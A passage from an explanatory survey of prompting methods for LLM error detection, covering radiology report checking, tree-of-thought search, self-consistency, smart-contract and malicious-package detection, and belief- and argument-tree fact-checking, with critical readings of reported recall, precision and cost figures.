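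In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) named five error types in the prompt, gave a few examples, and told the model to think step by step, split the report into sentences and review them one by one. They also told it not to change the report's content, because models tended to "correct" diagnoses that were not wrong.

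Such a ban would probably reduce false alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, examined a sample of 30 false alarms that OpenAI's o3 raised with a single prompt. In 12 of them, the model had replaced acceptable wording with another term and then flagged the original as an error. But Zhou and colleagues did not test their prompt without the ban, or without any of its other parts.

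Their main test set contained 1,431 natural errors. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 65%. The choice of model therefore made a difference of up to 24 percentage points, much more than RadCoT's average gain in recall of 8 points.

DeepSeek-R1's 89% is probably too high, because the team refined the prompt on 100 reports from the test set and used DeepSeek-R1 to help find candidate errors when labelling the data. A senior radiologist made the final labelling decisions. On a separate set of 200 reports, half of them error-free, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of errors and had a false positive rate of 3%. Senior radiologists found 78% on average and raised no false alarms. If 5% of reports contained an error, DeepSeek-R1's rates would give a precision of about 59%.

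Reviewing one sentence at a time can miss omissions, because no single sentence is wrong when the impression leaves out a tumour that the findings describe. On the separate set, DeepSeek-R1 found 78% of omissions but 97% of location errors. RadCoT's third and fourth steps have the model compare sections, so they should be better at catching omissions, though nobody has tested both procedures on the same reports.

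### What a direct prompt misses

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested only a direct prompt. They made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports, and the model had to label each version as containing an error or not, then classify the error. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the 1,024 errors and Llama 3.3 70B detected 54.0%. The table pools the results for CT, MRI and X-ray.

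| Inserted error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory diagnosis | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 78% | 66% |
| Wrong anatomical location | 68% | 52% |
| Physiologically impossible finding | 41% | 31% |

One of the impossible findings was "metal calcifications" in the brain. A radiologist would notice this immediately, but the rest of the report might not contradict it, so detecting it requires knowing that calcifications are not made of metal. RadCoT's comparisons between sections would not reveal such an error, though its checks of anatomy and terminology might.

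Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues see the results as evidence of a gap between fluent language and medical reasoning. But the study tested only one prompt, so it can't show whether written reasoning or a checklist would have narrowed that gap. Because every report in the study contained an error, a detector that flagged every report would have scored 100%. GPT-4.1's 66.5% is also close to the 65% that the older GPT-4 reached on different errors with Zhou and colleagues' elaborate prompt.

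### Rates in practice

In RadCoT's test set, 75% of the reports contained errors, far more than a hospital would see. Li and colleagues therefore estimated how a detector with 75% recall and a 9% false positive rate would do with fewer errors. If 5% of reports contained an error, it would flag 123 of every 1,000 reports, and about 85 of those flags would be false alarms, giving a precision of about 31%.

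Three studies ran detectors on ordinary reports without inserting errors, and precision varied widely. None of the studies compared RadCoT with another prompt.

| Detector | Reports | Share with a confirmed error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, single prompt | 1,000 | 1.2% | 6% |
| o3, separate passes | 1,000 | 1.4% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, named error types and examples | 800 | 14.6% | 57% |
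| Qwen3 | 95,582 | 4.6% | 90% |

The first two rows come from Kim and colleagues and the third from Shen and colleagues. Both teams checked only the reports that the detector flagged, so recall is unknown and the true share of faulty reports may be higher.

In the version with separate passes, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, first strips each report down to its findings and impression. Then o3 lists possible errors, and a second o3 prompt checks each one again. This cut false alarms from 179 to 74, while the number of real errors found rose from 12 to 14. It also lowered the cost of running the models by 43%, mostly because o3 had less text to process. The last prompt ran only on reports that o3 had already flagged, which kept the cost of the extra check low. This prompt can only withdraw flags, so adding it cannot create false alarms, whereas each prompt in the previous section's clinical-note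 detector was another chance to flag a note. Both versions in this study used the same checks, which suggests that the order of a detector's steps can matter as much as the list of checks.

The last row comes from a multicentre evaluation, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two senior radiologists labelled every report without seeing the model's answers, so the study can also measure recall, which was 99% for Qwen3. Its precision was 90%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.5%, far below the 9% estimated for RadCoT. Balanced accuracy was 98% at the first hospital and 94% at a second, which had 44,839 reports.

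These results are much better than the other studies would predict, and there are two reasons to be cautious about them. First, when Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared five models on a random 10,000 of the same reports, Qwen3 did best with an accuracy of 96%, but its accuracy on the full set was 99%. The mix of scans can't explain the difference, because accuracy was about 99% for each kind of scan. Second, a program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 95%.

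Before the two radiologists settled their disagreements over the labels, their agreement on which reports were faulty was equivalent to an F1 of 0.79. Qwen3 scored 0.94 against their final labels, so it matched those labels better than the radiologists had matched each other. That is possible, since two people who miss different errors can produce a good list together, but it would be impressive for a detector that sees only the text.

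### Errors that nobody listed

A checklist may draw attention away from anything not on it. Suppose the revenue document also said that the company was founded in 2031. None of the three steps at the start of this section covers that date, so a model that follows them closely could miss the error.

Most of these studies would not detect such a failure, because similar lists shaped both the prompt and the answer key. The 99% recall in the multicentre evaluation covers only five prespecified types of error. In the RadCoT study, a real error that the model found was counted as a false alarm if the hospital's records did not include it, which could have penalized the open-ended standard prompt more than the checklist. The system for reviewing technical standards also checks every proposed error against its 25 types, so an unusual error may never reach the final list, even if one of its prompts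 leads the model to find it.

Several of the radiology prompts include a category for "other" errors. With Zhou and colleagues' prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of the errors in this category. This is not good evidence that such a category helps models find errors the prompt doesn't mention, because the category may itself mention specific errors. Shen and colleagues' version, for instance, mentions dates, units and punctuation.

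A better test, which none of these studies ran, would remove one error type from the prompt, leave those errors in the documents, and measure how many the detector still finds. In the meantime, anyone using a checklist could also run an open-ended prompt on the same document and check its results with a second prompt to limit the extra false alarms.

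## Exploring several lines of reasoning before the verdict

A chain of thought follows a single line of reasoning. If the model begins with the shop closures in the revenue document and concludes that they contradict the rising revenue, it may never examine the growth rate. A list of checks prevents this only for the errors its writer thought of. Tree-of-thought prompting has the model come up with several possibilities itself, compare them and drop the weak ones.

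### How the search works

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, introduced the method for puzzles and writing tasks, not for error detection. They treat a problem as a tree in which each node is a partial solution, made up of the problem and the reasoning so far. Each branch adds one more step, which they call a thought. An ordinary program runs the search and calls the language model at every node. Whoever sets it up has four decisions to make:

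1. **What counts as a step.** It could be an equation, a crossword word or a writing plan. It should be small enough for the model to produce several good versions, but big enough for the model to judge whether it is promising.
2. **How to propose steps.** The program can sample *k* continuations separately, which suits long steps, or ask for *k* different ones in a single response, which avoids duplicates when steps are short.
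3. **How to score them.** The model can rate each partial solution separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare them all and vote for the best.
4. **How to search.** Breadth-first search develops several partial solutions side by side. Depth-first search follows the most promising one and goes back when it fails.

In breadth-first search, the program starts with the problem alone. At each step it generates *k* continuations of every partial solution it has kept, scores them all, and keeps only the best *b*. After a fixed number of steps, it takes its answer from the best one left. Depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches an answer or the score falls below a set limit. If the score falls below the limit, it prunes the branch, abandoning everything below that point, and returns to the previous node.

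One of the puzzles was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player could start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then use 10 − 4 = 6 and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 rated each proposed equation three times, and the program kept the five best. In May 2023, this method solved 74% of 100 hard games, compared with 4% for chain-of-thought prompting. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation.

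The advantage was much smaller on easier tasks. On 100 grade-school math problems, GPT-4 scored 90% with a simple tree of thoughts and 86% with a chain of thought. On 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, it scored 83% with the tree and 82% with the chain. Yao and colleagues explain that the StrategyQA questions mostly test outside knowledge, which a search through the model's own reasoning cannot supply. Judging whether a statement is factually correct is often more like answering these questions than like solving the Game of 24.

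### Voting, and trees within one response

Self-consistency also uses several lines of reasoning but does no search. It generates each chain independently, without scoring or pruning any along the way. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 complete chains for each question and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits a verdict of "error" or "no error" better than a free-form list of errors.

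Voting makes the model's usual answer more dominant, right or wrong. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out that with more samples the majority becomes almost certainly right if each chain is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if each is right less than half the time. If a single chain catches a subtle error 40% of the time, a majority of 15 independent chains would catch it only 21% of the time. The same vote would cut a false alarm that occurs in 40% of chains to 21%. Self-consistency should therefore remove occasional false alarms but also miss errors that the model only occasionally notices. Kamoi and colleagues found that it did not improve error detection.

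A tree-of-thought prompt that runs in a single response needs no outside program. In an early version, *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (2023), the model imagines three experts who each write down one step, share it and continue. Its published description gives one example as evidence, a question that ChatGPT 3.5 could answer only with the new prompt. Researchers have since used similar prompts for classification. In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), three simulated experts each reason about a speech transcript in up to two steps, and the model takes their consensus as its label.

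A tree-of-thought prompt answered in one response is a chain-of-thought prompt that specifies what the chain should contain. It differs from a search in two ways that matter for detection. First, the model writes each hypothesis with the earlier ones in its context, so the hypotheses are not independent. Second, no program checks that the model has scored the hypotheses or removes the ones it rejects, so the rejected ones remain part of the input for the verdict.

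### The revenue document as a tree

A tree for the revenue document could start with three hypotheses:

- A: the growth rate is wrong.
- B: the shop closures contradict the rise in revenue.
- C: there is no error.

The model then checks each one. For A, it divides 24 by 400, gets 6% instead of 8%, and rates the hypothesis "sure". It rates B "maybe", because closing a quarter of the shops would often reduce revenue. It rates C "impossible" once A is sure. If the program keeps A and B, the model next looks for a contradiction in B and finds none, since the remaining shops may have sold more. The tree ends with the right verdict, sentence 2, even if the model thought of the shops first.

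If the document correctly gave growth of 6%, hypothesis A would fail, but B would still look suspicious. If the prompt then asked for the most likely error without offering "no error" as a choice, the model would probably flag the shop closures. Even with that choice, the model would have to weigh "no error" against every suspicion on the list.

More hypotheses make this worse, because false alarms add up as they do over repeated prompts. If a detector accepts a real error 80% of the time and a false suspicion 10% of the time, five independent false suspicions about a correct document give it a false positive rate of 41%. In a faulty document with one real error and four false suspicions, it flags something 87% of the time. Compared with checking one suspicion, recall rises by 7 points and the false positive rate by 31, while d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.35. The additional recall comes from documents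 that the detector flagged for the wrong reason. A hypothesis list improves discrimination only if it leads the model to find an error it would have overlooked or to check each suspicion more carefully.

### A test on 400 programs

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts* (March 2026), Sardenberg, Busson and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and several versions of Claude and Gemini, on 400 smart contracts. These are programs that run automatically on a blockchain and often handle money. Half of them had known vulnerabilities and half counted as clean. The study compared direct, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompts, all without worked examples. With the tree-of-thought prompt, the model had to list several plausible hypotheses and justify a final choice in a single response.

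The paper reports precision, recall and F1. The other columns in this table follow from those numbers if half of the scored programs were vulnerable.

| GPT-4.1 | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70.1% | 89.7% | 78.8% | 38% | 76% | 1.57 |
| Chain | 65.3% | 98.1% | 78.8% | 52% | 73% | 2.02 |
| Tree | 64.1% | 99.1% | 78.1% | 55% | 72% | 2.22 |

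With the tree prompt, GPT-4.1 missed about 2 vulnerable programs instead of 21, but wrongly flagged about 111 clean ones instead of 76. Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure: F1 barely changes, balanced accuracy falls, and d′ rises considerably. The measures differ because d′ gives a lot of weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where the bell curve has thin tails. This also makes d′ sensitive to a few cases; if the tree prompt had missed four vulnerable programs instead of two, d′ would have been about 1.9. Bell curves of unequal width could also explain part of the rise.

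For someone checking programs, the consequences of missed vulnerabilities and false alarms matter more. If 5% of 1,000 programs were vulnerable and the rates stayed the same, switching from the direct prompt to the tree-of-thought prompt would catch about 5 more vulnerable programs and add about 164 false alarms. That might be worthwhile for programs that hold a lot of money, but not for routine checks.

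Other models changed in quite different ways. Each cell below shows the result with the direct prompt and then with the tree prompt.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% → 98% | 47% → 83% | 70% → 58% | 1.21 → 1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 93% | 83% → 57% | 58% → 68% | 1.39 → 1.30 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66% → 84% | 32% → 36% | 67% → 74% | 0.89 → 1.33 |
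| Claude 3 Opus | 84% → 59% | 46% → 32% | 69% → 64% | 1.11 → 0.70 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a change in threshold alone. With the tree, it flagged far more of both vulnerable and safe programs, but d′ stayed the same. GPT-5.2 flagged almost everything with the direct prompt, and the tree made it more selective, which raised balanced accuracy by 10 points without improving d′. Claude 3 Sonnet became better at telling the programs apart with the tree, though the chain helped it slightly more. Claude 3 Opus became worse with the tree. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku caught 46% of vulnerable programs with the direct prompt, but only 16% with the tree and 10% with the chain.

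Across the 16 models, the median change in F1 from the direct prompt was about 0.6 points for both chains and trees. The tree beat the chain for 7 models. Flagging every program would have given an F1 of 66.7%, and 14 of the 48 combinations of model and prompt scored below that. The paper concludes that the prompt should be chosen separately for each model, and these results support that better than they support any general ranking of the prompts.

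Some of the numbers cannot be right for a test with 200 programs of each kind. Five results for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini imply false positive rates above 100%. Recall should also be a multiple of 0.5%, but GPT-4.1's is 89.73%. The scores may average several runs or leave out some responses. The false positive rates calculated here are therefore approximate.

A more basic problem is that all the vulnerable programs come from DAppSCAN, a collection of weaknesses found in real projects, while the clean ones come from other collections, including the well-known Uniswap and OpenZeppelin projects. A model that recognizes widely used code could label it clean without checking it, so a detector that scores well here may be much worse at distinguishing a flawed program from its corrected version.

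The labels may also unfairly penalize detectors that flag programs readily. The known flaws include code that has no effect, an outdated compiler and a loosely specified compiler version. Sardenberg and colleagues treat the other programs as clean because they come from widely used projects, but some of these programs may have similar minor defects. Some of the reported false alarms could therefore be correct.

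### Naming the kind of flaw

In a second task, the models had to name the kind of flaw from a standard list. The score is weighted F1, which calculates F1 for each kind and gives common kinds more weight. Here trees did better than chains. Compared with the direct prompt, the tree raised the score for 9 of 16 models and the chain for only 4. The median change was a gain of about 2 points for the tree and a loss of 8.5 for the chain. (The results for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini are identical in every column, so one of them is probably a copying error, but leaving one out hardly changes the comparison.)

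Results for individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-5 gained 9.5 points with tree-of-thought prompting and lost 8.5 with chain-of-thought prompting. But GPT-4.1 lost 6 points with tree-of-thought prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 16, and GPT-4.1-nano lost 24.

A list of hypotheses probably helps more when the model has to choose among similar flaws, because writing down several candidates lets it compare them. When the model only has to decide whether there is any flaw, each additional candidate is another possible reason to say yes.

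Claude 3 Opus had the highest weighted F1 in the naming task, 90.8% with a tree-of-thought prompt, but with the same kind of prompt it missed 41% of the vulnerable programs in the first task. In the naming task it answered "none" only once. Asking which flaw a program has seems to have made it assume there was one. That assumption would be harmless if all the programs were faulty, but it is a problem for a detector that also has to pass correct ones.

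The sample responses show two ways a one-response tree can fail. For one program, Claude 3 Opus listed five possible flaws, including the right one, but chose a wrong one. For another, all five paths were reasons to consider the program safe, such as its protection against a common attack, and the model judged it safe despite its outdated compiler. Asking for several lines of reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model will consider different possibilities.

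### Malicious packages

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of prompt on 13 models. A package is a bundle of code that programmers can install, and attackers sometimes publish packages that steal data or damage the computer. The model read one file from each package and decided whether it was malicious.

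| Prompt | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.74 |
| Tree-of-thought | 0.67 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.58 |
| Self-consistency | 0.58 |
| Worked examples | 0.23 |

The tree scored higher than the chain for nine of the models, lower for three and the same for one, GPT-4.1, which got a perfect score with both. But the direct prompt scored higher than the tree for seven models and lower for five. As with smart contracts, the results depended heavily on the model. Switching from the direct prompt to the tree raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 0.15 to 0.77 and lowered that of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 1.00 to 0.15.

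This detection test was small, with 10 malicious files and 93 safe ones. A detector that caught all ten would score 0.74 with about 7 false alarms and 0.58 with about 14. The models mostly caught the malicious files. Recall fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, while precision did so in 51%. Precision would be even lower in practice, since Ryan and colleagues estimate about 73 safe packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, a detector with perfect recall and 7 false alarms per 93 safe files would have a precision of about 15%.

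The average for self-consistency combines three temperatures, which may understate its performance. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated samples should be nearly identical and voting among them should change little. Self-consistency scored 0.52 at that setting, below chain-of-thought's 0.62. At temperature 1, where the samples vary, self-consistency scored 0.67 and chain-of-thought 0.56.

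Worked examples improved GPT-4.1's results on clinical notes, but here most models given examples scored about 0.18, roughly what a program would get by flagging every file. GPT-4.1 was again the exception, with a perfect score.

The models also had to name the malicious behaviours in 370 packages, choosing from a list of 47. The prompt made almost no difference to their scores. Mean F1 ranged from 0.43 for the direct prompt to 0.49 for self-consistency, with the chain and the tree both at 0.46. This test was much larger than the detection test, and its results don't support the idea that trees are generally better at naming errors. The prompt did affect how many behaviours the models named. With the direct prompt, about a quarter of the usable answers left out some real behaviours but added no false ones. With the tree, only about one in eight did so, and more answers both left out real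 behaviours and added false ones.

Tree-of-thought prompting also produced fewer usable answers, roughly 7,300 out of 14,630, compared with about 11,400 for the direct prompt. The rest were lost to timeouts, badly formatted responses and other failures. Comparing accuracy only among the usable answers leaves out these failures.

### Proposing is easier to improve than judging

Tree-of-thought prompting is useful only if the model can recognize the better branches. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that branching adds alternatives but does little to control how the model checks each step and corrects errors.

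In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used one model to propose steps and another to judge them. They used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They tested the models on the Game of 24 and on puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth.

| Puzzle and proposing model | Direct | Chain | Tree, 8B judge | Tree, 70B judge |
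|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Game of 24, 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Truth-tellers and liars, 8B | 17.6% | 17.7% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Truth-tellers and liars, 70B | 39.9% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Using a larger proposer improved results considerably, while using a larger judge made almost no difference. With the small proposer, the tree did worse than the direct prompt on the Game of 24. The judge still has to be capable enough, since a 2-billion-parameter judge cut the large proposer's success rate from 33% to 11%. Yao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the Game of 24 with OpenAI's models. With GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 judging, the tree solved 64% of games, but it solved only 31% when the roles were reversed.

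This is a problem for using trees to detect errors. The hard part of the Game of 24 is thinking of a useful equation, whereas in a document it is easy to propose that a sentence may be wrong and harder to decide whether it is. A tree for error detection therefore depends mostly on judging, which improved least with model size in these tests. It also uses a detector to choose its branches, so the search can have the same weaknesses as direct detection.

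Those weaknesses can be severe. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge proposed solutions to several kinds of problem. Graph colouring means giving connected points different colours, and Blocksworld means planning how to rearrange a stack of blocks. In the table, a rejected solution counts as flagged.

| Problem | Recall, standard prompt | Recall, with reasoning | False positive rate, standard prompt | False positive rate, with reasoning |
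|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 90% | 99.8% | 21% | 4% |
| Graph colouring | 93% | 89% | 96% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | 81% | 92% | 15% | 24% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring, often because it described connections that were not in the graph. A search using this judge would discard most of its good branches. Asking the judge to reason step by step nearly solved the problem for the Game of 24, where checking takes only a few calculations, but it used 17 times as many output tokens. Step-by-step reasoning helped much less with colouring. If a tree search performs badly, improving the judge's prompt may therefore help more than adding branches.

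Pruning can also permanently discard the right answer. In Yao and colleagues' crossword test, GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct word because it was rare, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search came across the correct solution to three puzzles that the pruned search could not solve, but it performed worse overall because it spent more of its limited steps on bad branches. The same trade-off would apply to an error detector when a real error looks unlikely at first.

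*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested tree search on database queries and math problems, comparing it with sampling several complete answers and choosing the one a judge rated highest. In tests with simulated judges, tree search did clearly better only when the judge was right at least 90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct query from a pair only about 76% of the time, though it reached 94% on the math problems. With real models as judges, tree search brought negligible gains and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

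### The cost of branching

Yao and colleagues estimate that a tree can require 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain. On the Game of 24, a tree cost $0.74 per puzzle, about as much as 150 chains. Stechly and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 for 150 direct answers to each puzzle and used a program to pick out any correct one. This solved 70% of the puzzles, close to the tree's 74%.

The comparison gives repeated sampling an advantage, because the program recognized correct answers without fail, while the tree had to rely on GPT-4's own ratings. Without such a program, the majority answer from 100 chains was right only 9% of the time. Someone checking a report usually has no such program, since none can determine whether an arbitrary sentence is true. A program can check for arithmetic and other mechanical errors, so running one makes more sense than building a tree in those cases.

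Wang, Jain and colleagues compared methods at equal budgets, without a perfect checker. On the Game of 24 with GPT-3.5, self-consistency beat the tree by a considerable margin. With GPT-4, additional chains soon stopped helping, so the tree won easily when the budget was large. They also found that when several copies of a model debated, their answers became less varied with each round, while independent samples stayed diverse. The hypotheses in a one-response tree could converge in the same way, since the model writes each one after the earlier ones.

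Neither study of error detection in code gave all its prompts the same budget, so longer output could partly explain the cases where a tree did better than a chain. A full search would also take a lot of compute for long documents. Suppose it generates three hypotheses, rates each three times, develops the best two into three more each, rates those in the same way and then writes a verdict. That takes 31 calls to the model, most of which need the document, or at least its relevant parts, as input. For most documents, a prompt that rechecks existing flags, like the one in Kim and colleagues' radiology study, is a better first use of extra calls than a tree.

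## Breaking a claim into a tree of smaller claims

In tree-of-thought prompting, the branches are lines of reasoning, and the model judges which to keep. Several fact-checking methods instead use a tree whose branches are statements relevant to the claim being checked. The model judges each statement separately, and a fixed rule outside the model combines the judgments into a verdict. If the model is wrong about the claim but right about a statement that contradicts it, the rule can correct the mistake.

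### Building a belief tree

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, put the claim at the root of the tree and have the model write child statements for it. There are three ways to do this:

- Decomposition splits a claim into its separate facts. A sentence about the air pressure on Mount Everest and the temperature at which water freezes there becomes two statements.
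- Premises are reasons for or against the claim. The model decides whether the claim is true and then writes explanations for that answer.
- Corrections are alternative versions of the claim. The model turns the key fact into a question, answers the question five times without seeing the claim, and rewrites the claim to fit each answer.

The method first tries to split a claim into smaller claims. If the claim has only one part, the model chooses between premises and corrections. A split claim is true exactly when all its parts are true. For premises and corrections, a separate language model trained to compare sentences determines whether the parent and child are equivalent, one implies the other, or they contradict each other. The method discards unrelated children. The tree can grow to two levels below the root.

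The method measures the model's confidence in each statement by prompting it with "True or False?" and taking the probability that its next word is "True" rather than "False". Corrections automatically get a score of 1 because the model has just given them as answers.

These scores are unreliable, so Hou and colleagues measured how unreliable they are. They ran GPT-3.5 on 120 machine-written biographies with known errors and counted how often true and false statements received each score. Of the true statements, 65% scored 0.9 or more, but so did 32% of the false ones. (The paper's text gives the 65% for false statements in one place, but its table shows that it belongs to true ones.)

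### A small tree with numbers

Suppose the root is the revenue document's wrong claim that a rise from €400 million to €424 million is growth of 8%, and the model gives it a score of 0.95. The method starts by assuming that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Given the score alone, the probability that the claim is true is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32), or 67%.

Now add a premise, "Growth of 8% would have taken revenue to €432 million", which contradicts the root and also scores 0.95. If the root is true, the premise must be false, and a false statement has a 32% chance of scoring that high. If the root is false, the premise could be true or false, and the method gives each a probability of one half. The chance of the high score is then 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32, or 48.5%. The probability that the root is true becomes

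(0.65 × 0.32) / (0.65 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.485) = 57%.

A second premise like this one would lower it to 47%, and the claim would then be more likely false than true.

In a deeper tree, the calculation starts at the bottom. Each statement passes two numbers to its parent: how likely the scores in its part of the tree are if the statement is true, and how likely they are if it is false. For premises and corrections, the rule is

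L(u = z) = P(score of u | u = z) × ∏ᵥ [ Σₖ P(v = k | u = z) × L(v = k) ],

where u is a statement, v runs over its children, and z and k are each "true" or "false". At the root, the probability of truth is L(true) / (L(true) + L(false)).

Corrections count for more than premises because they get a score of 1, which the method assumes 80% of true corrections but only 20% of false ones would get. A single correction to 6% would take the root from 67% to 45%. Three different corrections that all contradict the root would take it to 12%, even though at most one of them can be right. This helps when the model doesn't know a fact. GPT-3.5 gave high scores to a false sentence about the scholar Adiele Afigbo and to each of its parts. But when asked for his date of death, it gave conflicting answers, which lowered the sentence's probability.

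### Results against simpler prompts

Hou and colleagues compared belief trees with a direct prompt that used the same true-or-false score, and with a chain-of-thought prompt sampled 20 times. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which samples 20 other responses and checks them for disagreements with the statement. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Test and model | Direct | Chain | SelfCheckGPT | Belief tree |
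|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | 0.755 | 0.563 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| FELM-Science, Llama 3 8B | 0.761 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | 0.760 | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| FactCheckGPT, Llama 3 8B | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.739 |
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 8B | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.770 | 0.740 |

The belief tree beat the direct prompt every time, usually by 0.02 to 0.04. Chain-of-thought prompting did very badly on FELM-Science, a set of statements about scientific topics, because the models accepted most sentences as true. Part of the gap may come from how the study measured confidence. The chain-of-thought score for a statement is the share of 20 answers that are "true". If all 20 are "true" for most statements, those statements tie, which pulls AUROC toward 0.5. The direct prompt produces probabilities, which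 can still separate a statement at 0.91 from one at 0.97.

An ablation test removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. On FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, a tree built only by decomposition scored 0.679 and one built only from premises scored 0.702, both worse than the direct prompt. Corrections alone scored 0.774, close to the full method's 0.791. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model answer the question again, and little from splitting the claim. The weights fit this explanation, because if the claim in the example had two parts, one scoring 0.95 and the other 0.1, its probability would fall only from 67% to 59%.

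Hou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is how long it takes. A claim that splits into three parts, each with five corrections, takes about 40 model responses, and the number grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. They also gave the chain and SelfCheckGPT more samples, but performance soon levelled off, so those methods would not have matched the tree even with the same running time.

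### Arguments for and against

In a belief tree, the model scores each statement in isolation. *ART* (Adaptive Reasoning Trees; Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also compares statements in pairs. One model writes arguments that support the claim and arguments that attack it. A judge model rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1, then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the stronger of each pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking players in a tournament, turns the wins into relative strengths θ, chosen so that argument a beats argument b with probability θₐ / (θₐ + θᵦ).

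Suppose each side has one argument, and the judge rates both 0.6 but picks the supporting one as stronger. The tournament gives the winner a strength of 1 and the loser 0. Averaging these with the ratings gives 0.8 for the supporting argument and 0.3 for the opposing one. The claim starts at 0.5 and moves toward 1 by half the difference between these averages, to 0.75, so the verdict is "true". With only one argument per side, the judge's comparison decides the verdict almost regardless of the ratings.

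The main experiments used this smallest tree on medical claims, on StrategyQA questions rewritten as statements, and on common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. In each set, about half the claims were true. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets.

| Model | Direct | Chain | Tree, same model as judge | Tree, Llama 3.3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 3B | 57.4% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 64.9% |
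| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 69.5% | 61.1% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5% | 54.3% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.3% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 80.1% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

When Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, the tree beat both simpler prompts for all four smaller models. But Llama 3.3 70B reached 79.5% when simply asked whether the claims were true, which is better than every tree it judged, so someone with access to it would do better to give it the claims directly. When the smaller models judged their own arguments, the tree never beat both simpler prompts on average. For Llama 3.3 70B, both prompts beat the tree on all three sets.

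Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the extra arguments add noise for larger models, which already reason well step by step. Adding a second layer of arguments cut Llama 3.3 70B's average from 74.7% to 59.1%. A stronger reason to use the method is that a reader can see which argument decided the verdict and dispute it.

### Fetching evidence at each branch

Neither method described so far looks anything up, so neither can supply a fact the model doesn't have. *RAGAR, Your Falsehood Radar* (Abdul Khaliq, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested a chain and a tree that both search the web. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, on 300 political claims with pictures. Half of the claims were true.

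In the chain, the model asks a question about the claim, answers it from search results, and decides whether to ask another, up to six. In the tree, the model asks three questions at each step, answers all three from searches, and keeps only the most useful answer before going on. In both methods, the model uses the same prompt to reach a verdict from the evidence, and it can also answer that the evidence is insufficient. The score is F1 averaged over true and false claims.

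| Verdict prompt | F1, chain | F1, tree | No verdict, chain | No verdict, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.77 | 0.84 | 46 | 21 |
| Step by step | 0.77 | 0.83 | 52 | 28 |
| Step by step, then further searches to check the answer | 0.81 | 0.85 | 29 | 13 |

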